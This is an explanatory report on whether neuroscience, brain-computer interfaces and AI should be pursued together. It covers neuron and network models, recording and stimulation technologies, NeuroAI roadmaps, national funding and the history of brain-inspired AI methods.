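# Combining neuroscience, neurotechnology and AI: is it a research priority, and is it safe?

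## What are brain-inspired AI and brain-interfacing AI?

Brain-inspired AI is artificial intelligence whose architecture, learning rule, hardware or training data engineers have modelled on the brain. Brain-interfacing AI interprets recorded brain signals or decides how to stimulate the brain. The two have less in common than their names suggest. The program in a brain implant that turns a paralysed person's intended movements into cursor movements can be an ordinary neural network, and a chip that imitates neurons may be used in a camera. Some researchers, companies and governments nonetheless argue that both belong in one programme, together with the neuroscience they draw on. Judging that argument requires some background on how neurons work, how artificial networks differ from them, and what today's instruments can measure or change in a living brain.

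### Neurons and artificial networks

A neuron is a cell that keeps a voltage across its outer membrane. At rest, the inside is roughly 70 millivolts more negative than the outside. Input from other neurons raises or lowers that voltage. If it rises past a threshold, channels in the membrane open, sodium ions rush in, and the voltage shoots up and falls back within a millisecond or two. Neuroscientists call this a spike, or action potential. It travels along the cell's output fibre to the synapses, the junctions with other cells, where it usually releases a chemical that slightly changes the next cell's voltage. A stronger input makes spikes more frequent or makes them come sooner, but doesn't make them bigger, so any information in a neuron's spikes must be in how often and when they occur.

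The simplest model that keeps these features is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. Its voltage V follows the equation

τ · dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + R · I(t)

where I is the incoming current, R is the membrane's resistance, and τ sets how quickly the effect of an input leaks away. Whenever V reaches the threshold, the model emits a spike and resets V. A spiking neural network is a network of units like this one, which communicate by brief discrete pulses. Real brains use those pulses sparingly. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, put the human brain at about 86 billion neurons and give typical resting rates of 0.5 to 4 spikes a second in recordings from the human cortex and hippocampus.

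Learning changes the synapses. The psychologist Donald Hebb argued in 1949 that the brain stores what it learns there, and the usual summary of his rule is that neurons that fire together wire together. As a formula, the change in a connection's strength is Δw = η · x · y, where x is the activity of the sending cell, y is that of the receiving cell, and η is the speed of learning. Real synapses are more complicated. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Zador, Fellous and colleagues, 2026), a paper that grew out of a US National Science Foundation workshop, describes some synapses that change within seconds, others that need minutes of sustained activity, and others that change only after hours, once the cell has built new proteins. Chemicals such as dopamine also act on whole brain regions at once and affect whether and how much the synapses there change.

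An artificial neural network keeps the idea of adjustable connections and drops most of the rest. Each unit takes in numbers x₁, x₂ and so on, multiplies each by a weight, adds them up, and passes the sum through a simple function f:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

Here b is a constant that the network also learns. The output y is a continuous value. There are no spikes and, in most designs, no voltage that builds up and leaks away over time.

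The weights are usually set by gradient descent, which aims to reduce the loss L, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on a set of examples. The training program calculates how a slight change in each weight would affect the loss, then moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers it: w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w, where η sets the step size. It calculates the slopes ∂L/∂w by working backwards from the output, layer by layer. Gradient descent therefore adjusts each weight using an error measured at the network's output, whereas Hebb's rule needs only information available at the synapse itself. Whether brains do anything equivalent to gradient descent is still an open question.

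Zador and colleagues point out that most deployed systems do not learn from experience after training, and that their weights stay fixed until the developer trains a successor. A language model can still use new text in its context window (the text it processes at one time) and look things up in outside documents. Zador and colleagues regard these as workarounds that imitate memory without real learning. Whether that is right depends partly on what "learning" means, since a model can pick up a new task from examples in its context. But the weights do not change, and what the model picked up is lost when the session ends unless another system stores it.

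### Four ways of borrowing from the brain

Engineers can copy the brain's architecture, meaning which parts connect to which. The usual example is the convolutional network, long the standard design for image recognition. Cells early in the visual cortex respond to small patches of the visual field, and a convolutional network similarly applies small filters patch by patch across an image.

Researchers can instead copy a learning rule from the brain. A network might update its weights by Hebb's rule, or by gradient descent with an added dopamine-like signal that increases learning when an outcome is better or worse than expected.

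Neuromorphic chips copy features of the brain's hardware. A conventional computer separates memory from the processor, and moving data between them uses far more energy than the arithmetic does. Neuromorphic chips keep memory and computation together and work mainly when a signal arrives. Intel's Loihi 2, for example, runs spiking neural networks and is idle when there are no signals to process.

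The remaining option is to train on brain recordings. A developer can train a model to predict how a particular animal's neurons respond to images, which produces a digital twin of that part of the animal's nervous system. Or the developer can train a network on an ordinary task and add a second term to the loss, L = L_task + λ · L_brain, where L_brain grows as the network's internal activity departs from recorded brain activity and λ sets the weight of that term. Copying an architecture, a learning rule or a chip design requires first understanding something about the brain. Training on recordings might provide the benefit without that understanding, if the recordings capture whatever makes brains work well.

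These choices are largely independent. For example, engineers often train spiking networks with a version of gradient descent, and many run them on conventional chips.

The vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can explain an information-processing system, which makes it clearer what each kind of borrowing takes from the brain. The computational level is the problem the system solves, the algorithmic level is the procedure and representations it uses, and the implementation level is the physical machinery. For an owl finding a mouse in the dark, the computational problem is to infer direction from the tiny difference between the sound's arrival times at its two ears. One algorithm for this compares the two signals at a range of delays and picks the delay at which they match. Nerve fibres that delay the signals and cells that fire when two spikes coincide can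 implement this algorithm, but an engineer could also run it on a laptop.

In this scheme, a neuromorphic chip copies the implementation. Brain-like architectures and learning rules mostly copy algorithms, and so does training on brain recordings, because the recordings capture the brain's representations. None of these necessarily copies the problem the brain is solving. That would require finding out what the brain optimises, its equivalent of a loss function. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) lists this as a separate proposal at the computational level. Mineault and colleagues put biophysically detailed simulation of a whole brain at the opposite end, and expect it to be many years away and computationally very inefficient. They doubt that any one level will be enough, because nobody yet knows which details of the brain produce the desirable properties.

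"Brain-inspired" is a loose label that covers both a chip that saves energy by computing only when spikes arrive and a language model trained with an extra loss term based on brain scans. Evidence that one works is hardly evidence about the other.

### Recording brain activity

A brain-computer interface (BCI) is a device that links brain activity to a computer, either through an implant or from outside the skull. It uses neural data, which means measurements of nervous-system activity and whatever can be inferred from them. A BCI's capabilities depend first on its sensor, and every sensor involves a compromise between detail, speed and avoiding surgery.

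Electrodes implanted in brain tissue record the spikes of single neurons. Surgeons have most often used the Utah array, a grid of 96 stiff electrodes. Neuralink's N1 implant has 1,024 electrodes spread over 64 flexible threads. Both record from only a tiny fraction of the brain's 86 billion neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues report that a Utah array can usually distinguish well under 150 neurons, all in a small patch of cortex. Electrodes placed on the cortical surface (electrocorticography, or ECoG) still require opening the skull but do not penetrate the brain. They pick up the pooled activity of roughly 500,000 surrounding neurons, according to *Brain-computer interface*, a review for clinicians (Jain, Raveendran and colleagues, 2026).

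Electroencephalography (EEG) needs no surgery. Electrodes on the scalp measure the summed voltage of large groups of neurons that are active at the same time. The skull weakens and blurs this signal. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the faint magnetic fields that the same activity produces. It locates the source more accurately than EEG but requires a complex, expensive installation.

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) and functional ultrasound track changes in blood, not electrical activity. Active neurons draw more blood to the area around them. fMRI detects the resulting change in oxygen, while functional ultrasound uses the echoes of very rapid sound pulses to detect the change in blood volume. Both methods are slow because the blood response takes seconds, and better electronics cannot change that. Jain and colleagues put the peak of the fMRI signal 3 to 6 seconds after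 the neural activity begins.

The figures below for EEG, MEG, fMRI and functional ultrasound come from Zhang (2026), in *Applications of functional ultrasound brain-computer interfaces in neurological diseases*.

| Method | Position of the sensor | Spatial detail | Time resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implanted electrodes | In the brain tissue | Single neurons | About a millisecond |
| ECoG | On the brain's surface, under the skull | Pooled activity of many neurons | Milliseconds |
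| EEG | On the scalp | About 10 mm | About 1 ms |
| MEG | Outside the head | About 5 mm | About 1 ms |
| fMRI | Scanner around the head | About 1 mm | About 3 s |
| Functional ultrasound | Usually over an opening or window in the skull | About 0.1 mm | 1 to 2 s |

The EEG figure is somewhat optimistic, since Jain and colleagues give a resolution of a few centimetres. Functional ultrasound looks like the best compromise in the table, but the skull obstructs it. It works through the soft spot in a newborn's skull, but in adults, according to *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, good signals require a surgical window or a skull implant that lets sound through. Even a resolution of 0.1 mm is far too coarse to pick out one neuron's spikes.

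A decoder is an AI model that turns recorded brain signals into text, speech, images or commands. In a simple EEG example, electrodes on the scalp over the movement areas of the cortex pick up a rhythm of 8 to 12 cycles a second when a person is at rest. About two seconds before a hand movement, the rhythm starts to weaken on the side opposite that hand, and it weakens in much the same way when the person only imagines moving. Software cleans the signal and measures the strength of the rhythm at each electrode. A classifier that has learned from earlier trials which pattern goes with which hand then predicts the hand, and the device moves a cursor left or right. The person sees the result and adjusts. Decoders for speech or images use richer signals and much larger models but follow the same steps.

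### Stimulating the brain

*AI and Neurotechnology*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, sorts devices into those that read neural data, those that "write" by changing the nervous system's activity, and those that do both. Writing is currently cruder than reading.

Electrical stimulation comes in a strong and a weak form. In deep brain stimulation, the strong form, a surgeon places an electrode in a structure deep in the brain and connects it to a pulse generator, most often to treat movement disorders such as Parkinson's disease. The weak form sends a current of a few thousandths of an ampere between electrodes on the scalp. *Non-invasive brain stimulation in cognitive sciences and Alzheimer's disease* explains that this current is too weak to make neurons fire. It can still change how readily they fire. Transcranial magnetic stimulation uses a coil held against the head, whose rapidly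 changing magnetic field induces a current in the tissue beneath. It can make neurons fire without surgery, but it mainly reaches the outer layers of the cortex.

Focused ultrasound could reach deep parts of the brain without surgery. A beam of low-intensity sound passes through the skull and acts mechanically on the cells at its focus, either by opening channels in their membranes or by briefly deforming the membranes. *Neuromodulatory Effects of Transcranial Pulse Stimulation (TPS) in Neurological and Psychiatric Disorders* gives its precision as 1 to 10 mm, even in deep structures such as the thalamus. However, researchers cannot yet reliably predict how the beam will affect its target. Caffaratti, Slater and colleagues (2026), in *Ultrasound neuromodulation hypotheses on the directionality of effects and community resource*, pooled 52 experiments on healthy volunteers to find out which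 settings enhance brain function and which suppress it. They found statistical trends for the beam's intensity and for the share of the time it is on, but had too little data for machine learning to improve on those results.

All these methods act on large populations of neurons. In laboratory animals, researchers can target chosen cells with optogenetics, which involves genetically altering the cells so that light can switch them on and off. Zanichelli and colleagues consider this unworkable in the living human brain for now, for ethical and technical reasons.

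In closed-loop stimulation, a device records brain activity, a program determines whether and how to stimulate the brain, and the next recording shows the effect. Brain-interfacing AI has the most autonomy here because a person does not have to approve each pulse.

### NeuroAI and the claim of convergence

NeuroAI is research that uses computational principles from brains to build AI, and uses AI to study brains. *NeuroAI*, an introductory essay by Zador on the neuroscience news site The Transmitter, excludes using AI just to sort neuroscience data, because this is no different from using AI in any other science. For Zador, using AI to study brains means using neural networks as models of the brain, which turn a vague hypothesis about how neurons compute into something researchers can run and test.

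Neuro-AI convergence is the bigger and more contestable claim that neuroscience, neurotechnology and AI now advance one another, and that people should therefore pursue them together. The progress is supposed to form a loop. AI interprets brain data that human analysts could not, researchers use the better data to learn how brains compute, those principles improve AI, and the improved AI is used to study the brain again. The loop works only if every step does, and the evidence for the steps is very uneven.

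AI is an established tool for processing brain data. Decoders are one example, and mapping the connectome, the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them, is another. To make this map, researchers slice a preserved brain into extremely thin sections, photograph them under an electron microscope, and trace each neuron from section to section. They used to do the tracing by hand. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost per neuron fell from about $16,500 for the first worm connectome to around $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. They credit both AI tracing and faster microscopes.

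The step from data to principles has worked in small circuits. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a model of the fruit fly's visual system in which Lappalainen and colleagues fixed the wiring according to the connectome, then trained the remaining parameters to detect motion. The model's neurons developed direction preferences that biologists had already measured in real flies, and the result depended heavily on getting the wiring right. Larger brains are harder, and more data of the same kind may not help. Suppose that neuron A tends to fire just before neuron B. A may drive B, or a third neuron may drive both with different delays, and a recording of A and B alone can be consistent with either explanation. Stimulating A and watching B would help to settle the question. This is a good reason for neuroscientists to want better stimulation, and to doubt that recordings alone will reveal the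 brain's principles, however capable the AI that analyses them. The recordings are also far from complete, since no method has yet captured individual spikes from more than 90 percent of the neurons in any animal at once.

Ideas from neuroscience have helped improve AI before, and convolutional networks and reinforcement learning both owe something to the field. But David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel published the account of the visual cortex that influenced convolutional networks in 1962, long before anyone had an AI decoder or a map of a fly's brain. The precedent supports learning from brains in general, but it is weak evidence for the loop, which needs principles that come from the new, AI-assisted data and then improve AI. For now that is mostly a hope. Mineault and colleagues, who favour the programme, describe many of its proposals for safety as embryonic. The NIH BRAIN Initiative, the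 US government's main neurotechnology programme, welcomed the "convergence of brain science and AI" in *Bridging Brains and AI* but conceded that NeuroAI is still in its infancy and waiting for data.

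## Why do advocates call the combination a priority, and is there time for it to pay off?

Advocates who accept that NeuroAI is immature still want governments to fund it now. Some think AI lacks abilities every animal has, and that neuroscience is the best place to look for them. Others want an alternative ready in case today's AI stops improving, or fear that rival countries will pull ahead in brain interfaces. The main objection is that neuroscience moves more slowly than AI, so the results may come too late to matter.

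### The embodied Turing test

In the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge converses in writing with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. Zador, Escola and colleagues (2023) proposed an "embodied" version in *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*. An artificial animal, either a robot or a simulation, passes if its behaviour cannot be told apart from the living animal's. Each species has its own test, so an artificial beaver might have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel might have to jump through trees. They thought no AI system at the time was close to passing.

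Advocates start from evolution, which has been refining perception and movement for more than 500 million years. Abstract thought is much newer (the roboticist Hans Moravec guessed less than 100,000 years old), and they think it works only because the older abilities support it. They conclude that most of the work of building general AI lies in matching animals, and that the step from there to human intelligence would be considerably smaller. If so, neuroscientists are well placed to help, because most of their data come from animals.

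The proposed roadmap runs from worms and flies through fish and rodents to primates. For each species, researchers would build a virtual body from measurements of the animal's skeleton and muscles. They would use neural recordings and wiring maps to design a controller for it, then compare the virtual animal's behaviour with video of real ones. Controllers that worked could later be used in robots. Zador and colleagues asked for researchers with training in both fields, more basic research on neural computation, and a shared computing platform on the scale of a particle accelerator or a large telescope.

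They also answered the familiar objection that engineers don't study birds to build better planes. They replied that the pioneers of aviation did study birds, and that modern aeronautics isn't trying to match what birds do. An engineer who wanted a machine to fly through dense foliage and land gently on a branch would be wise to study birds. This reply is good when the goal is a household robot, but much weaker for software that proves theorems, which nobody needs to work as an animal does.

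The test is limited as an argument for neuroscience because it measures only behaviour, and a conventional network built without brain data could pass it. To find out whether the brain is a useful guide, researchers would have to compare a brain-based controller with a conventional one that had the same body, training data and computing power.

The predicted order of progress also looks doubtful. In their 2026 paper from the National Science Foundation (NSF) workshop, Zador and colleagues acknowledge that language models now solve open problems in mathematics, while no system can make an omelette in an unfamiliar kitchen. This supports the claim that physical skills are hard for machines, but it is evidence against the claim that abstract reasoning must be built on them.

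### Three gaps and a twenty-year roadmap

About seventy researchers and programme managers attended the workshop in August 2025. Zador and colleagues developed a research programme from it that addresses three gaps in current AI. They think scaling, which means training larger networks on more data with more computing power, is unlikely to close these gaps by itself.

One is interaction with the physical world. A child who learns the word "heavy" has already spent months picking things up, whereas a language model learns it from the words that appear around it in text. Zador and colleagues want engineers to design a robot's body and controller together, just as animals' bodies and nervous systems evolved together. Springy tendons, for example, store and release energy during walking, which leaves the nervous system less to control. They also want robots to learn by predicting the results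 of their own actions.

Another gap is learning after deployment. Zador and colleagues suggest copying the brain's two memory systems. The hippocampus stores individual episodes quickly, and the cortex slowly extracts what many episodes have in common. During sleep, the hippocampus replays these episodes to the cortex, so new memories can become permanent without overwriting old ones.

Advocates would give robots layers of control that work at different speeds. When a person's head turns, a reflex moves the eyes in about 10 milliseconds to keep the gaze steady. New glasses make that reflex inaccurate. The cerebellum detects the error, corrects it over hours or days, and transfers the correction to the circuit that runs the reflex. A robot could similarly have a fast lower layer with mathematical safety guarantees and a slower upper layer that learns.

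The last gap is efficiency in energy and data, where the brain's advantage is hard to dispute. The energy gap has also grown. Training took about 1 gigawatt-hour of electricity for GPT-3 and about 50 for a recent frontier model, according to the two papers.

These are the workshop paper's main milestones. A world model here is one that predicts what will happen next, including the effects of the robot's own actions.

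| Area | Within 5 years | 5 to 10 years | 10 to 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital twins | Coarse model of the mouse brain, about 70 million neurons | Primate brain, based on its connectome | Working model of the human brain and peripheral nerves |
| Physical interaction | Robots that keep learning and pull back from damaging force or heat | World models that work on real robots; fleets that pool experience | Robots that act autonomously in ordinary human surroundings |
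| Learning | Several memory systems in one model | Models that represent their own uncertainty; learned control above safe lower layers | Agents that learn for years without losing old skills |
| Efficiency | Shared chip projects; smartphone AI processors in robots | Three-dimensional chips that combine sensing, memory and computation | Performance of today's large clusters on less than a kilowatt |

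AI's gap in physical skills is already narrower than the workshop paper suggests, and conventional methods are closing part of it. Zador and colleagues write that AI passes the bar exam but cannot clear a dinner table and wash the dishes. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence demonstrated a model called π0.5 that tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had not encountered in training. In January 2026 the company Figure showed a humanoid robot unloading and reloading a dishwasher without human help. Both are the companies' own demonstrations, and they don't establish how often the robots would fail in an arbitrary home. Still, the developers achieved these results mainly by training large networks on more data, with little help from new neuroscience. Zador and colleagues also mention learned controllers that walk over natural terrain and race drones at champion level.

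Zador and colleagues say that five-year projections in fast-moving fields tend to be too optimistic and ten- to twenty-year ones too conservative. They cite the Human Genome Project and the US BRAIN Initiative, which they say both beat their long-term goals. The European Union's Human Brain Project is less encouraging. It ran from 2013 to 2023 and aimed to map the human brain and model its function, but it left behind a useful research platform and no working simulation of a human brain.

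Cost is a further problem for the mouse model. A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons, 500 times as many as the roughly 140,000 in the complete fruit fly connectome. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that recent zebrafish work cost roughly $100 per neuron. At that rate, mapping a mouse brain would cost $7 billion, ten times the BRAIN Initiative's peak annual budget. A coarse model might not need every connection, and the price is falling, but five years looks optimistic here too.

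### Insurance against a stall

Companies invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year in AI. According to Zador and colleagues, nearly all of it goes to transformers, the network design behind today's language models, which developers train on huge fixed datasets and run on graphics processors. The researchers accept that scaling may well keep producing gains. But new architectures take a long time to develop, and companies are under pressure to exploit the one that works. Zador and colleagues therefore want public money to keep alternatives in development, "whether the current paradigm plateaus in three years or in fifteen".

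This is an argument for insurance, and it doesn't require a confident prediction that scaling will fail. Let p be the probability that current methods stall, q the probability that NeuroAI then supplies a remedy nobody else would have found, G the value of that remedy, and C the cost of the research. Counting only this benefit, the research is worth funding if

p · q · G > C

Suppose the programme costs $1 billion a year for ten years, and that restarting stalled progress would be worth $300 billion, on the order of one year's AI investment. The research is then worth its cost if the chance of a stall (p) times the chance that the research provides a remedy (q) is above about 3 percent. A 30 percent chance of a stall and an 11 percent chance of a remedy would just meet that threshold. These numbers are made up, but they illustrate why someone who expects scaling to succeed might still want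 to fund an alternative.

The difficult quantity to estimate is q. Replacements for the transformer could come from mathematics, control theory or the AI companies' own experiments, and the case for insurance supports all of these. Zador and colleagues use history to argue for the brain in particular. They add perceptrons (the first trainable networks) and attention mechanisms to the precedents of convolutional networks and reinforcement learning, though how much credit neuroscience deserves for each is disputed.

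The classic case against this approach is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), an essay by Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. Sutton observed that in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers made early gains by building their own understanding of the problem into their programs, then lost to general methods, based on search and learning, that kept improving as computers got faster. By that reasoning, a larger network will make a hand-designed artificial hippocampus redundant, because it too builds in human knowledge.

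The lesson may not count against borrowing a learning rule from the brain. Sutton objects to building in what people think they know, and he favours general methods that can discover things for themselves. The brain's way of learning might be such a method. His essay does set a demanding standard, which is that a brain-inspired design should keep its advantage as computing power grows. A design that outperforms others only on small networks would be poor insurance.

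Recent progress also lowers the estimate of p. In 2023, Zador and colleagues wrote that language models struggled with many basic aspects of causal reasoning and physical common sense. The 2026 workshop paper describes the best models as impressively robust within language. It still lists confident falsehoods as a problem, but most of its examples of brittleness now come from driving, robotics and industrial monitoring. Three more years of the dominant approach have removed several weaknesses that advocates once cited. This progress doesn't prove that the trend will continue, and it leaves the workshop paper's case about continual learning and energy largely unaffected.

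### National programmes and rivalry

The strategic argument is mostly about BCIs and China. China's 2025 national strategy calls for major technical breakthroughs by 2027 and two or three world-class companies by 2030, according to Reuters' *China could see widespread use of brain-computer tech in 3-5 years*. In March 2026, China's new five-year plan made BCIs a core future industry, alongside quantum technology and nuclear fusion. Reuters counted more than ten active Chinese trials of implanted BCIs, about as many as in the United States, with plans to enrol more than 50 patients during the year.

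Deployment is also advancing. Chinese regulators approved an implanted BCI for sale that same month, a world first according to the state-run Global Times' *Chinese regulators aim to accelerate integration of BCI technology with AI*. The government plans to begin a nationwide pilot of a Chinese system in top hospitals by 2027, according to China Daily's *Homegrown BCI system set to expand* (2026).

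In September 2026 the Chinese Academy of Sciences listed BCIs among its priority fields for 2026 to 2030, but Inside BCI's *Chinese Academy of Sciences names brain-computer interfaces a priority field* (2026) notes that the academy published no BCI budget or milestones. The city of Tianjin has been more specific. It wants 50 competitive BCI companies by 2027 and plans a group of investment funds, which ECNS's *Tianjin boosts status as BCI powerhouse* (2026) puts at over 10 billion yuan.

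The other figures in this table come from Hensing and Schlecht (2025), in *Action Potentials*, a study of neurotechnology and European security policy.

| Programme | Funding |
|---|---|
| US BRAIN Initiative | Nearly $700 million in 2023, its peak year |
| DARPA, the US military's research agency | Several neurotechnology programmes of $50 million to $100 million each |
| China Brain Project | About $450 million officially confirmed for the first phase; up to $16 billion in media reports |
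| Tianjin's BCI funds | Over $1.4 billion planned by 2030 |
| EU Human Brain Project | €607 million over ten years |
| Private US neurotechnology deals | About $1.5 billion in 2024 |

These sums cover different periods and purposes, and the range for China is so wide that nobody outside its government can confidently say who spends more. All of them are small beside the AI industry's annual investment. The American figure has also fallen. Hensing and Schlecht report a 40 percent cut to the BRAIN Initiative followed by a further 20 percent cut, leaving its budget at slightly less than half its peak.

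The EU has no neurotechnology strategy. *Towards an EU Neurotechnology Strategy*, by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, argues that the EU should adopt one. The EU has set aside €300 million to encourage the purchase of new life-science products, but this money is not specifically for neurotechnology.

Military agencies have been involved for decades. According to Hensing and Schlecht, DARPA has funded work on both brain injury recovery and battlefield uses, including interfaces that need no surgery. IARPA, its US intelligence counterpart, ran a programme to improve the reasoning of people who already performed very well. In China, a science commission under the Central Military Commission has reportedly overseen programmes on "human-machine fusion intelligence", and its director has called a human-machine hybrid the highest form of future intelligence. The director's remark expresses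 an ambition, and the programmes are too secretive for outsiders to judge their results.

This rivalry is weak evidence that the research is valuable. It shows that governments think it might be, but each government is partly responding to the others. Officials and laboratory directors also have an interest in describing a race. For example, Ni Guangjian, who told ECNS that BCIs are "a core arena for global technological competition", helps to run a BCI laboratory in Tianjin. China's targets are mostly for companies, products and patients, and it could meet those by helping people recover from strokes, without learning anything that improves AI.

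Some programmes aim to improve AI. The China Brain Project has brain-inspired AI as one of its two objectives, and IARPA paid for a map of part of a mouse's visual cortex in the hope of better algorithms. But most of the money and nearly all of the deadlines concern medical devices. When Ming Dong, who directs the same Tianjin laboratory, told Global Times what combining BCIs with AI would achieve, he described improvements to BCIs rather than to AI. He said language models would make the interfaces more natural to use and help with a shortage of good EEG data.

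A government could still have good reasons to invest. Hensing and Schlecht worry about dependence on foreign suppliers for devices that might one day be common, and about hostile interference with those devices. Xiaomeng Lu, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, says in The News International's *China's brain-computer interface market could reach $920m by 2028* that Beijing sees BCIs as a potential successor to electric cars, and that Washington has so far given the field little attention. These are reasons to have a domestic neurotechnology industry whether or not AI researchers can still learn anything from the brain.

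### The timing objection

The best figures on timing come from advocates. In a 2024 roadmap led by the philanthropic Amaranth Foundation, Mineault and colleagues measured how quickly the number of neurons that researchers can record at once has grown. They used a language model to search 44,000 neuroscience abstracts for relevant papers, added earlier databases, and filtered the results down to 151 papers. They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the number of neurons in recordings since 1990.

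For electrophysiology, which records neurons with electrodes, the number doubles every 5.2 years. For calcium imaging, in which a microscope films neurons that glow when active, it doubles every 1.6 years. Mineault and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power used for AI doubles every 6 to 10 months.

A quantity that doubles every d years grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) in t years. Over five years, that gives:

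- electrophysiology: 2^(5/5.2), or about 2 times
- calcium imaging: 2^(5/1.6), or about 9 times
- AI compute: between 2^6 and 2^10, or about 64 to 1,000 times

The difference is enormous, but neurons and computing power are different things, and more of either brings diminishing returns. Mineault and colleagues find that digital twins improve by roughly the same amount each time the data are multiplied by a given factor, so doubling the number of neurons brings only a modest improvement.

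This is a serious problem for the longer-term milestones. At the current rate, the number of neurons recorded with electrodes would grow about 14-fold in twenty years. Mineault and colleagues expect recordings of 10,000 neurons to be common in 2035, which is still a tiny fraction of a human brain. The number recorded with imaging is growing much faster and might reach 10 million by then, but imaging is largely confined to laboratory animals. Building a working model of the human brain within twenty years would require either a much better way to record from people or a way to model the brain without most of its detail.

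The objection is weaker against ideas. Hubel and Wiesel recorded from one cell at a time, and that was enough to suggest the design of convolutional networks. A new learning rule might likewise come from a small, well-designed experiment. But nobody can schedule such a discovery, and engineers took decades to turn Hubel and Wiesel's work into a practical technology.

How much time there is depends on the forecast. Zador and colleagues note that some leaders in the field predict artificial general intelligence within a few years. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*), and the combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. That survey is now old, and the same researchers might give an earlier date today. If general AI arrives in 2030, only the first column of the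 roadmap is relevant, and electrode recordings will have grown by about 70 percent. Arrival in 2047 would leave time for the whole roadmap, at least in principle.

Short forecasts for general AI weaken some arguments for NeuroAI more than others. The argument for funding it as insurance holds up fairly well, because the research would be needed only if current methods stall, and a stall would leave more time to do it. If general AI arrives by 2030 without help from neuroscience, the money spent on that insurance will have been wasted. Short forecasts do more damage to the hope that brain research will make AI safer, because safety methods are most urgent if powerful AI comes soon, which is when neuroscience is least likely to have them ready.

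Mineault and colleagues believe that enough money and coordination could cut the doubling time for electrophysiology to two years. Recordings would then grow almost sixfold in five years, which is still much less than even the slower estimate of growth in compute. They call this faster pace structurally feasible but give no budget for it, and their foundation has an interest in the field.

AI can also extract more from existing data. Mineault and colleagues describe work by Wang and colleagues, who trained a model of the visual cortex on about 66,000 neurons from eight mice and then adapted it to a new mouse. With 16 minutes of recording from the new mouse, the adapted model predicted the neurons' responses as well as a model trained on 76 minutes from that mouse alone. This nearly fivefold reduction in recording time is close to what the proposed acceleration of electrophysiology would deliver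 in five years.

Savings like this could make the pessimistic calculation misleading, since it counts neurons without considering how well researchers use them. But AI cannot do much to speed up surgery, animal training or the months of follow-up that trial patients need. AI research has fewer such delays because most of its experiments run on computers. An AI system good enough to transform neuroscience would probably speed up AI research even more, leaving neuroscientists less time.

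## How much have brain-inspired architectures improved AI?

The precedents that advocates of NeuroAI cite can show where an idea came from, but not whether its biological detail made it work. To test that, researchers need an ablation, which removes one part of a system to measure what it contributed. They also need a fair baseline, meaning an ordinary network with the same training data and about the same computation. If the baseline used less computation, a network with two brain-like modules might perform better only because it ran for longer.

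### The history of borrowed ideas

Zador and colleagues begin their workshop paper by claiming that the major leaps in AI originated in neuroscience. The papers that introduced convolutional networks support this claim well, but the original papers for three other famous examples support it less well.

Hubel and Wiesel found two kinds of cell in the cat's visual cortex. Simple cells respond to an edge at one place and angle, while complex cells respond to the same edge anywhere within a small region. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima built the neocognitron, a network with alternating layers that imitated the two cell types. He credited Hubel and Wiesel for the idea. Yann LeCun later trained a similar design by gradient descent.

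LeCun also ran something close to an ablation in *Generalization and Network Design Strategies* (1989), training several small networks on 320 handwritten digits and testing them on 160 others. A network with one ordinary hidden layer, in which every unit received every pixel, got 87 percent right. Using two hidden layers and connecting each unit only to a small patch raised this to 88.5 percent. Making units at different positions share the same weights raised it to 94 percent when done in one layer and 98.4 percent when done in both. The networks also had different numbers of units, so the comparison doesn't perfectly isolate each change, but most of the gain came with weight sharing. Weight sharing has a loose precedent in the brain, which has similar edge detectors for all parts of the visual field. But real neurons have their own synapses and can't share weights, so the most useful part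 of the design was an idealisation of the biology.

In experience replay, a learning program trains on random samples of its stored past experiences, as well as on what has just happened. Long-Ji Lin introduced the method in 1992 to make better use of experience that was hard to collect. That was two years before Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton published the classic demonstration that a rat's hippocampus replays the day's activity during sleep. The biological description of the method became prominent in 2015, when Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind used replay in a network that learned to play Atari games (*Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*). Their network scored about 317 points at the game Breakout with replay and about 10 without it.

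Replay therefore matters a great deal, but its benefit can be explained purely by statistics. Consecutive frames of a game are nearly identical, and gradient descent works badly on a long run of near-duplicates. Random sampling breaks up the run. Rats often replay places in the order they visited them, which wouldn't break it up. Mnih and colleagues' ablation is evidence that reusing old data helps, but it doesn't show whether reusing it the way the brain does would help.

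With temporal-difference learning, AI was ahead of neuroscience. This method trains a program to predict future reward by comparing each prediction with the next one:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) is the reward the program expects from its current situation, r is the reward it receives on the next step, V(s′) is the reward it expects from then on, and γ is a number of at most 1 that discounts later rewards. If δ is positive, things have gone better than expected, and the program raises V(s). Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed the idea in the 1980s from psychologists' models of how animals learn to associate a signal with food. In the early 1990s, Wolfram Schultz recorded dopamine neurons in monkeys and found that they fired when juice arrived unexpectedly. Once a monkey had learned that a signal preceded the juice, the neurons fired at the signal instead, and briefly fell silent if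 no juice came. Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague pointed out in 1997 that δ behaves the same way. The psychology of learning had thus helped AI, which then gave neuroscience a theory of dopamine. AI researchers later built programs that predict the whole range of possible rewards instead of the average, and neuroscientists then found signs that dopamine neurons in mice also encode this range.

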